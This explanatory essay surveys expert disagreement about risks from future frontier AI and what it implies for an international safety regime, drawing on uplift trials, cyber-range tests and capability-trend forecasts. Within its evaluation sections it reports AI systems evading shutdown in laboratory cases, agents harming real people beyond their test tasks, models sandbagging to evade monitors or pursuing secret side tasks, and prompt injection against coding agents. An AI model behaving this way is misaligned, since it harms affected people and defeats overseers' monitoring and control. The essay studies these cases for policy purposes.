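# Scientific disagreement about the risks of future frontier AI models, and what it means for international institutions

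## What the dispute is about

An international AI safety regime would be a set of rules, procedures and organisations through which states jointly govern the dangers of the most capable AI. Whether to build one, and how strict to make it, depends partly on science. Researchers can test existing AI models, so they have a fair but incomplete idea of what those models might do. They can't test models that haven't been trained yet, and experts disagree widely about them. That disagreement could be a reason against a regime, because states would be regulating something nobody understands, or a reason for one, because the alternative is to wait until the models exist to learn what they do.

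More than 100 experts helped to produce the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research. The contributors largely agreed that capabilities are improving faster than many experts anticipated, and that current ways of managing the risks are improving but insufficient. They disagreed about the future, specifically how quickly capabilities will improve, how severe the risks may become, and whether today's safeguards will prove adequate.

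### Models and generations

A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model whose capability is at or near the highest reached so far. A general-purpose model can do many kinds of task, such as writing text, writing code or operating a computer. A model stops being a frontier model when better models overtake it. Later generations are the frontier models that developers have not trained yet.

The line between a current model and its successor can be blurry. Developers first train a model on very large amounts of data, then refine it in a stage called post-training. Bengio and colleagues report that since early 2025, gains in capability have come increasingly from post-training and from letting a model use more computing power while it works on an answer. In principle, a model that passed its safety tests in spring could therefore be noticeably more capable by autumn without anyone training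 a new one from scratch.

These tests are capability evaluations, which measure what a model can do, including whether it can perform dangerous tasks. Developers usually run them before release. Many use the results to decide when extra safeguards or restrictions apply, based on stated levels of ability called capability thresholds. The same experts count twelve companies that in 2025 published or updated documents setting out such policies.

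### Misuse, malfunction and wider harm

Misuse is the easiest risk to picture because people already use AI models to run scams, make sexual images of real people without their consent and assist in cyberattacks. The larger fear is that a model could help a novice build a biological or chemical weapon. That risk depends on uplift, which is how much a model improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task compared with the other tools that person has. A model that only repeats textbook information gives little uplift, even if its answers look alarming. In 2025 several developers released models with additional safeguards because they could not rule out, from their tests, that the models would meaningfully help novices. They had not established that the models were dangerous, and the wider dispute is also about how to act when the evidence is inconclusive.

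AI malfunctions range from a chatbot inventing a fact to loss of control, in which people can no longer direct, correct or stop an AI system. Bengio and colleagues, using evidence published before December 2025, judged that the systems of that time lacked the capabilities for loss of control but were improving in relevant areas, such as working autonomously. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI*, written by 40 scientists and published in July 2026, expressed more concern. It stated that the risk grows significantly as people give AI systems more freedom to act, and cited laboratory cases in which systems violated safety instructions to avoid a shutdown. It is unclear how much we can learn from such cases, since systems may behave differently in ordinary use.

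Wider social harm comes from very many people using AI systems more or less as intended. Employers may hire fewer young workers, and people who lean on the tools may get worse at thinking critically. Bengio and colleagues call these systemic risks. (EU law uses that term for something else, the risk of large-scale harm from general-purpose models.)

Researchers now have solid data on AI-generated fake media and software security, but for risks that would come with future capabilities they rely on modelling exercises, controlled laboratory studies and theory. The dispute about later generations of models is therefore sharpest over weapons and loss of control, where the feared event depends on abilities that models may not have yet and a single occurrence could be very bad.

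### Not knowing, in three senses

People on every side of the argument call the risks of later models "uncertain", and they can mean quite different things by it.

Sometimes the outcome is unknown but the probability is known. An insurer cannot tell which driver will crash this year but can tell roughly how many in a thousand will. AI has a few numbers of this sort. The United Nations panel, for instance, cites tests in which attackers hid instructions in material that widely used coding agents read, and got the agents to run malicious commands in up to 84% of attempts. With a good number in hand the decision is close to arithmetic. If a safeguard costs *C* and would prevent a loss of size *L* that has probability *p*, it is worth having when

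$$p \times L > C, \quad \text{or equivalently} \quad p > C/L.$$

Engineers in mature safety-critical industries often work to numerical reliability targets. Computer scientists cannot yet offer robust, quantified assurances of that kind for AI systems.

Deep uncertainty means that experts do not agree on the probabilities of different outcomes, or on the theory that would yield those probabilities. AI progress up to 2030 is an example. It could stall because data or energy run short, continue at its recent pace, or speed up sharply because AI systems start to accelerate AI research. Bengio and colleagues treat all three as plausible. There is no set of past cases from which to count how often each happens.

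Comparing a measure's cost with the expected loss it would avert still helps a little. Suppose a measure costs 1 and would avert a loss of 100, so that it is worth taking if the probability of the loss is above 1%. A government can act without settling who is right if the serious estimates run from 2% to 40%, but not if they run from 0.1% to 10%. Disagreement about the probability matters to the decision only when the estimates fall on both sides of the break-even point. This reasoning is harder to apply to an AI treaty because people also dispute the cost of the measure, the size of the loss, and whether the measure would work.

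Disagreement among confident experts can look just like deep uncertainty from the outside. Suppose one expert is nearly certain that people will be able to control later models and another is nearly certain that they won't. Averaging their estimates gives a probability of about 50%, which neither expert believes, and discards the useful information about why they differ.

Forecasts of AI's economic effects differ widely. According to the panel, conservative forecasters expect AI to add under 1% to total factor productivity (output per unit of labour and capital combined) over ten years, while in one scenario of full automation output rises roughly tenfold and real wages fall sharply. A large study that collected forecasts from economists, AI researchers and others found that the vast majority of the disagreement was among people assuming the same AI progress, who still disagreed about how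 labour markets would absorb it. Even perfect knowledge of the next models would therefore leave most of this disagreement unresolved. This is a reason not to assume that better tests will produce agreement about AI's risks, although disputes over weapons or loss of control may well be different, since they depend much more on what the models can do.

### The evidence dilemma

Governments have to make choices about frontier AI before scientists have strong evidence of its benefits or risks. Bengio and colleagues call this the evidence dilemma. Acting early may entrench ineffective or harmful rules, but waiting for conclusive data may leave society exposed to serious damage.

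The United Nations panel puts more emphasis on timing. Policymakers need evidence to make consequential decisions well, but by the time it exists, it might be too late to prevent the harm. UN India's *AI explained*, a short public guide to the panel's findings, says the technology may also have moved on by then. This is a separate problem, because the evidence would concern models that developers have already replaced.

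A rough calculation shows how fast replacement could go. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled human would need, that the model completes at a given success rate. The panel cites a finding that for certain software tasks this length has been doubling every four to seven months. At that pace it grows between three and eight times in a year. A careful study that takes a year to design, run and publish would then describe models whose successors handle tasks several times as long. (Time horizon measures competence at software work, and nobody should read it as a measure of danger.)

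Bengio and colleagues give two main reasons why the evidence is slow to arrive. Developers cannot always predict what behaviour will emerge when they train a new model, and they keep much of what they do know to themselves. The experts add that market failures and coordination problems can persist even when the evidence is available, which complicates any plan to wait for it. For example, a company that knows about a risk may still release its model because a rival is about to release one.

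The word "dilemma" may also make the choice sound starker than it is, because some interventions, such as a law requiring developers to report incidents, themselves produce evidence. The United Nations panel lists several ways to narrow the gap, including tests that researchers keep updating, study of what goes on inside models, and monitoring after release. It concludes that the dilemma is "serious but not insurmountable".

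Neither group of scientists has a mandate to prescribe policy, but others have been quicker to draw conclusions. At the launch of the panel's report, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments "do not wait" (UN News, 2026). Yoshua Bengio, the computer scientist who chairs the International AI Safety Report and co-chairs the UN panel, stated in a press release that science currently cannot guarantee that AI will not cause catastrophic harm as its capabilities increase (United Nations, 2026). That seems right, but it is a weaker claim than it sounds, because science can't give such a guarantee for many things and the statement includes no probability. Arguing from it to a treaty requires a further premise, usually precaution, the principle that lack of full scientific certainty is no reason to postpone action against grave harm. That principle does not determine which action to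 take.

### What a regime could contain

The case for international action rests on the fact that AI products and their effects cross borders. In *International Institutions for Advanced AI* (2023), Ho, Barnhart and colleagues argue that national regulation may therefore fail to manage the risks even inside the country that adopts it. (Several of them worked at Google DeepMind or OpenAI, whose models an international regime would cover.) They list eight functions that international institutions could perform. Four concern research and access: supporting safety research, building consensus on opportunities and risks, developing frontier AI, and spreading access to it. The other four concern rules: setting safety norms and standards, helping to implement them, monitoring compliance, and controlling inputs such as computing power.

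For the dispute about later generations, what counts is how much a regime asks of states. In rising order, it could include:

- shared assessment, through a scientific assessment body that reviews research for governments without making policy, as the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) does;
- common standards for how developers test models and which safeguards they apply, much as states agree on standards for civil aviation;
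- monitoring, meaning audits, evaluations or licences that show whether developers and states keep to the standards, with nuclear inspections as the usual comparison;
- binding limits on what anyone may train, release or supply.

Of the measures Ho and colleagues discuss, controlling inputs comes closest to binding limits. Their example is the export controls by which the United States, Japan and the Netherlands restricted sales of advanced chips and chip-making equipment to China. Those states imposed limits on another state, but an international regime would need states to accept limits on themselves. Ho and colleagues expected even monitoring to be highly difficult across major geopolitical divides.

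The items on this list also require very different amounts of prior knowledge. States can set up an assessment body while disagreeing completely about how dangerous later models will be, because the body's purpose is to investigate that question. They need some idea of what to limit, and at what level, before they can agree on a limit. Someone can therefore consistently think the science is far too weak to support binding limits but good enough for shared assessment, a position that is missed by asking only whether people are for or against a regime.

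Some international institutions for AI already exist. Besides its scientific panel, the United Nations has a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which first met in Geneva in July 2026 and will meet again in New York in May 2027, according to Mila, the Quebec AI institute that Bengio founded. There is also the International AI Safety Report, a series of AI summits, a network of national AI safety institutes, a joint committee of two international standards organisations, and work at the OECD, an economic organisation of mostly rich countries. The UN panel describes the venues for dialogue outside the UN as thematic, partial and ad hoc, and its own mandate excludes military AI. None of these bodies has the power to stop a developer from training a model.

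There are three competing positions on what to add. The first is to gather evidence before making binding rules. Its supporters want states to invest in research, testing and reporting, and to hold off on binding one another until they know better what they are regulating. The second is to act before the evidence is in. Its supporters argue that proof of a catastrophic risk may come only with the catastrophe, so states should accept limits now and relax them if the fears turn out to be unfounded. The third is to agree now on rules that take effect if later evidence triggers them. Its supporters want states to make conditional commitments, in which they promise one another to take a specified measure if a specified test result or event occurs.

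## What is known about the risks of current models

All three positions assume that scientists understand current models fairly well and that the main uncertainty is about future ones, but this is roughly right only for some risks. For others, the evidence is essentially one trial of models that developers have since replaced, or a company's judgment of its own product.

### How evaluators reach a judgment

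Evaluators first need a task that stands in for the harm. They cannot ask volunteers to make a dangerous virus, so they pick a harmless one that takes similar skills to make. They also cannot let a model attack a real company, so they build an imitation of a company's computer network, called a cyber range. The results measure performance on the substitute task, and someone has to argue that they carry over to the real harm.

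Next the evaluator measures how well the model does with the tools that a capable user would give it. The set-up strongly affects the result. Models read and write text in small chunks called tokens, and they usually do better on long tasks when they are allowed to use more tokens. A low score may mean that the model can't do the task, or only that the evaluator allowed too few tokens or provided poor software.

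For misuse, the evaluator also needs a comparison with people who don't have the model. Uplift can be written as a ratio,

$$U = \frac{p_{\text{AI}}}{p_0},$$

where $p_{\text{AI}}$ is the share of people who complete the task with the model and $p_0$ is the share who complete it with other tools, usually the ordinary internet. If 30% succeed with the model and 30% succeed with a search engine, then $U = 1$ and the model adds nothing. Few developers have paid for a control group. When the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, compared seven developers for *Human uplift trials* (2025), it found such a trial at only one of them, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a bioweapon. (Even a precise value of $U$ leaves out how many people would try, which no test of a model can measure.)

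Evaluators usually switch the model's safeguards off for these tests, because a refusal would hide what the model can do. They then have to assess the safeguards separately. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), for example, reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of requests in a set of attempts to trick it into forbidden help with cyberattacks, up from 59% for the older GPT-5.6 Sol. About one request in twelve still got past the model's refusals, though OpenAI also uses automated filters and account monitoring. Safeguards are much less effective when a developer publishes the model for download, because users can retrain it to remove them.

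Finally, the developer compares the results with a capability threshold. One clear success can show that a model has an ability, but testers can never fully rule an ability out, because someone else might get better results from the same model. For this reason, several developers added extra safeguards in 2025 when they could not rule out uplift to novices. Developers also write the thresholds themselves, and as the United Nations panel points out, there is no standard test for them and no outside verification.

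### Novices in a biology laboratory

The best public evidence on biological uplift is a randomised trial from the summer of 2025, reported in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026). The trial recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. It randomly assigned 76 of them to use the internet with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, without the filters that normally screen for dangerous requests. Participants had eight weeks, a fully equipped laboratory and a list of objectives, but no instruction in how to meet them. Their five tasks together modelled making a virus from its genetic sequence, and the main measure was how many people completed the three central ones.

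Only four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). Nine successes are too few to establish that AI gave no uplift. The researchers had planned the trial on the assumption that 18.8% would succeed without AI and 40.4% with it. Because so few people succeeded, they calculate that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, so it would probably have missed a real effect of that size.

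The researchers also pooled all five tasks in a statistical model that they chose after seeing the results. They estimated that novices with AI were about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task as those without it, with a 95% interval from 0.74 (about a quarter less likely) to 2.62 (more than two and a half times as likely). There are other hints of a modest benefit. People with AI were ahead at 21 of the 22 steps that the researchers tracked, and more of them kept cells alive through several rounds of growth (68.8% against 55.3%, just short of the usual standard for statistical significance). Yet both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, above any single AI model, perhaps because hand skills are easier to learn by watching someone.

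I take this as good evidence against very large uplift from the models of mid-2025 for people like these participants, and much weaker evidence about anything else. Hong and colleagues left out obtaining materials and setting up a laboratory, both of which would make a real project harder. But an attacker might have more than eight weeks, or more skill at prompting than participants gained in four hours of training. The researchers warn against using their figures to estimate the worst case. No comparable trial with 2026 models appears to be public, so the most rigorous study of uplift covers models more than a year old.

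Before the trial, specialists and people with strong forecasting records predicted that novices would have success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it. They overestimated both how well novices would do and how much difference AI would make, even though the models already existed.

### Attacks on simulated networks

Evidence about cyberattacks is better, mainly because a model can carry out the whole task on a computer. Evaluators don't have to test how well a novice performs with the model's help, and they can easily repeat the test.

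The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests frontier models, built a test environment called The Last Ones that simulates a 32-step attack on a company network, from first reconnaissance to full takeover. AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities*, from April 2026, reports that Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to do so. It finished in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average, compared with 16 for the next best model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, published a month later, reports that a newer version of Mythos Preview finished in 6 of 10 attempts and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 in 3 of 10.

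Each model made only ten attempts. Three successes in ten are compatible with a true success rate of about 7% to 65%, and six in ten with about 26% to 88% (95% confidence intervals), so these results alone can't establish that the newer version was better. They do show that the models could succeed, which matters most to an attacker who can keep trying. AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack small, weakly defended networks once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network, because the test range had no defenders and setting off alarms carried no penalty.

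AISI then spent five months building a harder range, Zero Energy, with stronger security controls and no deliberately planted route in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published on 1 December, reports that both OpenAI models solved the range in every run they completed, while GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its attempts, and a typical run took about 15 hours and cost $168. According to Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours*, AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range.

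Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) lists several caveats. The network had automated protection, but nobody was monitoring it. It was small and had no cloud services, unlike most real companies. A mistake in the router's configuration let the models reach protected systems more easily than AISI had intended. The National Cyber Security Centre, the UK government's authority on cyber defence, cautioned that the result does not prove that AI can reliably break into any hardened organisation, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*.

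AISI wants people to read the results as "a floor, not a ceiling", according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026). I think this is right about the models' ability, since better software or a human partner could only help them. But attacking a real company with a security team is a different task, and the models might do worse at it. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra, with safeguards, on 3 September, and AISI published this result almost three months later, so even a well-funded government tester can publish its results months after people start using a model.

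### Anthropic's verdict on Claude Opus 5.5

Developers make most of the judgments about whether their models have dangerous capabilities. Anthropic has two thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. A model reaches the lower one, CB-1, if it can significantly help someone with a basic technical background make known weapons. It reaches the higher one, CB-2, if it can substitute for very scarce human expertise in making novel weapons. Anthropic (2026) treats Claude Opus 5.5, released in September, as having reached CB-1 and concludes that it has not reached CB-2.

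Unlike the other finding, CB-1 is a decision about safeguards made under doubt, and Anthropic does not present it as proof that current models help people build weapons. Anthropic did not demonstrate that Opus 5.5 gives novices significant help. It reasoned that the model is broadly as capable as earlier ones that it had "conservatively treated" as able to give such help. It also wrote of Claude Mythos 5.1, released the same month, that it is hard to say with full confidence whether any model passes this threshold.

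Anthropic did reach a finding on CB-2, based on specific weaknesses that specialists found when they probed the model. The model struggled to produce original ideas, sometimes misrepresented scientific papers because it relied on their abstracts, and made errors that users without expertise did not notice. The last weakness is less reassuring than the others, because a team with some experts would catch the errors.

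Outsiders can check very little of this and mostly have to trust Anthropic. *Review of the CB risk determination in the Claude Mythos 5.1*, an independent assessment of the public evidence on a model that performs similarly, agrees that the model probably falls short of CB-2. But the reviewers found that Anthropic's judgment relied heavily on perhaps fewer than ten experts, only three of whom gave feedback on chemical weapons. They estimate that human participants in one automated test had two to ten times the model's resources, so the model's score may be too low. They also found no sign that Anthropic had asked a third party to examine the chemical and biological evidence, although it had done so for other risks. None of this suggests that Anthropic reached the wrong conclusion.

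### Why tests stop giving answers

The United Nations panel lists six problems with measuring AI. Developers design most of the safety tests and choose which results to share with governments. Models may have memorised the answers to public tests. Many tests have become too easy. Models can deceive people, and they may detect that they are being tested. Finally, methods for testing agents (models that act through tools for long periods with little oversight) are underdeveloped.

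OpenAI ran into two of these problems with GPT-6 Astra. On 7 August 2026, before the model's release, it announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it "cannot rule out" that Astra had reached its Critical threshold for cybersecurity. A model meets this threshold if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected real-world systems without human help, or devise and carry out a new kind of attack on protected targets when given only a general goal. One public benchmark was no longer useful because Astra scored 100% on it and OpenAI was concerned that test material had ended up in the training data. OpenAI built a replacement from 20 recently disclosed flaws and had experts test the model against a hardened browser and operating system. By 1 September it had concluded that Astra met the threshold.

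"Cannot rule out" can thus be a temporary answer or a long-standing one. For Astra's cyber abilities, 25 days of further work changed it to "yes". It has remained the answer for biological uplift since 2025, because the experiment that would settle the question takes months and requires many volunteers working in a laboratory.

A test that has become too easy gives only a lower bound on what a model can do. AISI's collection of shorter cyber tasks is nearly too easy for the latest models. Only six of its tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, and the latest models solve almost all of those six, for which there are few human timings. AISI could still rank the models only because it set a token cap that it admits is low. METR, a research non-profit that estimates time horizons for software work, has the same problem. In *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026),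 it called measurements above 16 hours unreliable with its current tasks.

Longer and harder tasks would fix that, but they would have drawbacks. They would help less with evaluation awareness, a model's ability to detect that it is being tested. Such a model could behave better than usual during the test or deliberately do badly on dangerous tasks, whether or not someone had instructed it to. Developers' main protection is to read the reasoning that a model writes out before it acts. This currently works well for Claude Opus 5.5. Monitors that could see its reasoning almost always caught it trying to carry out a secret side task, but on one test it succeeded 49% of the time when they could not see its reasoning.

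Monitoring already offers less protection with GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that Astra could deliberately underperform without detection when testers pushed it to evade the monitors, and that it was less likely than its predecessor to reveal incriminating information in its reasoning. OpenAI had told the model to evade the monitors, so the result is not evidence that it does so unprompted, and overall the company found Astra more obedient to safety restrictions than GPT-5.6 Sol. Still, a low score on a dangerous task is now weaker evidence that a model cannot do the task.

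Some of these errors make models look more dangerous than they are. Memorised answers and undefended networks do this, and so do written biology tests, because models outscore experts on them but help novices only modestly in a real laboratory. Other errors, such as small token budgets, exhausted tests and deliberate underperformance, make models look safer than they are. Nobody knows the net effect, which probably differs from one risk to another.

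### Harm from the tests themselves

In the summer of 2026, AI agents undergoing cyber tests reached real systems outside the tests. In an incident at AISI, agents with internet access took sustained action against real people, which went beyond what their task required. AISI's *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) describes this as one of several such incidents across the sector. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests, tightened internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran. By 1 October it could resume most of the paused tests.

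Evaluators had set out to measure what the agents could do if told to attack, but the agents caused harm without being told to, in a setting that people had believed was under control. Anthropic responded by raising its estimate of the risk that its models act in unintended ways from "very low" to "low", citing greater uncertainty.

Once testers have seen a behaviour, they can at least look for it. OpenAI built a new test that checks whether a model tries to break into surrounding security systems when its assigned task is too hard. GPT-5.6 Sol, tested without the safeguards it has in public use, tried to in 56% of runs, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging for this behaviour, but it is little evidence about behaviours nobody has thought to test for.

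### Where knowledge is good, fair and poor

There is good evidence about scams and fake media, and about what models can do in software security under test conditions. In security, results from ordinary use support the test results. The UN panel reports that Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, fixed 20 to 30 security flaws a month in 2025, and 423 in April 2026 after it started using advanced models to look for them.

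Knowledge of AI attacks on organisations that defend themselves is fair. Evaluators know that the newest models can break into a hardened network that nobody is monitoring, but they have not published a test against a competent security team. Knowledge of effects on employment is also fair, because statisticians can count jobs but struggle to explain why the numbers change. The panel cites a relative fall of roughly 15% in employment among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, and Danish data showing effects near zero.

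I would rate the public evidence on known biological weapons between fair and poor. It consists of one good trial, which tested old models and produced an estimate with a wide uncertainty interval, and company assessments that err on the side of caution. The evidence on novel weapons is poor, because all that is public is the opinions of a handful of experts, which outsiders haven't been able to examine.

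Knowledge about loss of control is also poor, for the more basic reason that evaluators have no agreed proxy for it, the way a harmless virus can stand in for a dangerous one. They can count how often a model oversteps its limits in staged scenarios. Anthropic found that Claude Opus 5.5 attempted this in 1.5% of cases, and that all the attempts were minor. But the reliability of this figure depends on the model behaving the same way when it doesn't suspect a test. The premise that scientists have a fair sense of present risks is therefore weakest for weapons and loss of control, the areas where they disagree most.

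## Why that knowledge does not carry over to later models

Even complete test results for today's models would not show what later models can do. A forecaster would have to predict which abilities more training will produce, how quickly developers will work, what methods they will invent in the meantime, what people will do with the new models, and whether today's safety methods will still work. Researchers can predict some of this, but mostly averages over short periods.

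### Training error and abilities

Developers can predict one property of an untrained model quite well. A language model learns by guessing the next token in a very large body of text. Its average error at this, called the loss, falls along a smooth curve as the developer adds data and computing power. Researchers call such curves scaling laws. The best-known one, which Jordan Hoffmann and colleagues at DeepMind published in 2022, has the form

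$$L = E + \frac{A}{N^{\alpha}} + \frac{B}{D^{\beta}},$$

where $L$ is the loss, $N$ is the number of adjustable values in the model, $D$ is the number of tokens it trains on, and $E$ is the error that would remain however large both became. Researchers estimate the constants from small training runs and then use the formula to predict a large one.

The formula predicts a model's average loss over every kind of text and has no separate term for skill at chemistry or hacking. A small drop in loss could come from slightly better predictions on all text or from much better predictions on a rare kind.

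A small improvement on each step of a task can also produce a large improvement on the whole task. Suppose a task takes 100 steps, every step has to be right, and the model gets each step right with probability $p$, independently of the others. It then completes the task with probability $p^{100}$, which is about 0.6% when $p$ is 95% and about 37% when $p$ is 99%. A test of single steps would show a gain of four percentage points. If an evaluator instead ran the whole task ten times with the weaker model, all ten runs would most likely fail, and the evaluator might conclude that the task was far out of reach.

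In practice, errors are not independent, and a model can correct some of them. If the weaker model learned to fix half its mistakes, its effective success rate per step would be 97.5% and it would finish about 8% of the time, without becoming more skilled at any single step. Agents do seem to have this trouble with long tasks. According to Live Science's *AI can handle tasks twice as complex every few months*, METR's researchers observed in 2025 that agents struggled more with stringing actions together than with the individual steps. Models at the time almost always succeeded at tasks that take a person under four minutes, but only about 10% of the time at tasks that take more than four hours.

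Researchers have argued for years about sudden gains in ability. In 2022, Deep Ganguli and colleagues at Anthropic wrote in *Predictability and Surprise in Large Generative Models* that loss improves predictably with scale, while particular abilities can appear abruptly. For example, small versions of OpenAI's GPT-3 almost always failed to add three-digit numbers, but the largest usually succeeded. Other researchers collected many similar cases that year and called the abilities "emergent" because nobody could have predicted them by extrapolating from smaller models.

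Rylan Schaeffer and two colleagues at Stanford University replied in 2023 with *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They argued that most of the jumps came from the scoring method. An addition test that gives no credit unless every digit is right hides steady improvement on each digit. When they gave partial credit, the jumps mostly turned into smooth curves.

Schaeffer's explanation is probably right in many cases, but it is of limited help to forecasters. An attacker needs to complete the whole task. To predict success from a smooth measure, a forecaster has to know beforehand which steps matter, how many there are, and how well the new model will do each one. In 2024 Schaeffer was the lead author of another paper, on why predicting specific abilities had "remained elusive".

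Later work has had more success with ordinary tests. Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, used about 7,000 saved versions of models from 2022 to 2026 to estimate the highest score achievable with a given amount of training computation. They fitted these ceilings to earlier generations and checked them against later releases. On four of six tests, the error was below 2%. In mathematics, however, later developers got better results from the same amount of training computation, so the ceiling kept rising. A forecaster in 2023 would have had trouble predicting which test would be the exception.

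### Methods, tools and computing at the time of use

The gains in mathematics probably reflect a change in training methods. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, attribute recent progress in mathematics and coding to methods in which a model generates its own attempts and learns from whether they succeed. These methods work best when a computer can check the answer quickly. They note that advances in biology may have to rely on slower, noisier or more expensive feedback from the real world. The abilities that grow fastest in later models will therefore depend partly on which training methods developers find, and a curve fitted to results from the old methods can't predict what they will find.

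Outsiders also know much less about reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) than about the older kind of training. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, note that scaling laws for reinforcement learning remain largely unpublished. Developers may be able to predict its results better than the public record suggests, but a government could not check whether they can.

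A model's abilities also depend on how much computing power it uses when answering. Reasoning models use more because they write out intermediate steps first. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) reports that every model that advanced the frontier after October 2024 was a reasoning model. Even strong models do much worse without the written steps. According to *Estimating No-CoT Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, which used 43 sets of test questions, GPT-5.5 had a 50% success rate on questions that take people roughly three minutes when it had to answer straight away. On METR's software tasks, where models can write out their reasoning and use tools, the best models manage tasks that take people many hours. Because the tasks differ, the ratio between these times is not an exact measure of how much written reasoning helps, but the benefit is clearly large.

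Tools also affect what a model can do. In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, Gary Marcus, a long-standing critic of claims about language models, credits much of the recent advance to code interpreters, automatic checks and harnesses (the software that runs a model and feeds results back to it) rather than to larger models. He offers this as a reason for calm. But if he is right, anyone who writes a better harness can make an existing model more capable than it was when tested.

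### Two years of the time-horizon trend

Most tests are of little use for long forecasts. Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* explains that scores on a test that has become too easy can't be compared with scores on its harder replacement. METR devised the time horizon metric to put easy and hard tasks on one scale.

METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how METR measures a model's 50% time horizon. METR times experts on more than a hundred software tasks, runs each model on the same tasks, and fits an S-shaped curve relating the model's success rate to the time experts took. The 50% time horizon is the task length, in expert time, at which the curve crosses 50%.

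In the first published trend, the horizon doubled about every seven months over six years. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) gives a doubling time of four months, and Chan and colleagues put it at about three months since 2024. These rates lead to very different places. The table starts from a horizon of 16 hours and runs each rate forward for two years, using

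$$H = 16 \times 2^{24/d},$$

where $d$ is the doubling time in months.

| Doubling time | Doublings in two years | Horizon after two years | Human work at 40 hours a week |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 months | 3.4 | about 170 hours | about a month |
| 4 months | 6 | about 1,020 hours | about six months |
| 3 months | 8 | about 4,100 hours | about two years |

People who accept the same past measurements can therefore make forecasts for models two years away that differ by a factor of 24, only because they extrapolate from different periods.

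The starting value is uncertain as well. METR distrusted its readings above 16 hours because it had too few hard tasks. To find the task length at which a model succeeds half the time, METR needs some tasks that the model usually completes and some that it usually fails. Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*, gives the example of Claude Opus 4.6, for which METR's central estimate was 12 hours, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. The model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the set, so few tasks remained that could show the limit of its ability. Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of early 2026 could have been real or a statistical artefact.

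The human times are also rough. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026), a reanalysis posted on the forum LessWrong, found that the doubling time moved by less than 10% in every variation tried. The horizons were less stable, and a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Applying that factor to the 16-hour starting point would widen the range between the projections for four- and seven-month doubling times from about 170–1,020 hours to about 75–2,360 hours. The reanalysis also could not test whether METR hired stronger people for harder tasks, which could affect the doubling time itself.

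It isn't clear that each doubling of the time horizon is an equal advance. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed 228 tasks and 26 models without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes people. Tasks that take people 30 minutes were barely harder for models than tasks that take 2 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier for a model than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Part of the fast growth in earlier years may have come from models progressing through the range where longer tasks were barely harder.

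METR has since added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), published on 20 November, describes the update. Newsroom America reports that some abilities continued to grow exponentially but that models were weaker at tasks requiring judgment. For instance, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of them useful.

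Critics of the trend have long complained that the tasks are too tidy. Nathan Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, points out that the tasks are scored by computer, that they involve no other agents, and that few include penalties for mistakes. METR acknowledges such differences from real work, and its follow-up work found that performance drops substantially when people judge the work as a whole. Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, compares the trend with OpenAI's data on real research tasks inside the company. He finds that at 80% reliability, the length of task its models could handle grew far more slowly between June and October 2026 than extrapolations of METR's chart implied. The data cover only four months at one company, but forecasters should give them some weight because they come from actual work.

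### AI that speeds up AI research

Every row of the table assumes a constant doubling time. AI systems now do much of the work of building their successors, which could shorten the doubling time.

Chan and colleagues made the best-known case for this in September 2026. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two pioneers of modern AI, along with Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI and Jack Clark of Anthropic. They ask whether automated research could cause an intelligence explosion, in which years of progress take months or less. Better AI would act as a larger and faster research workforce, which would produce still better AI.

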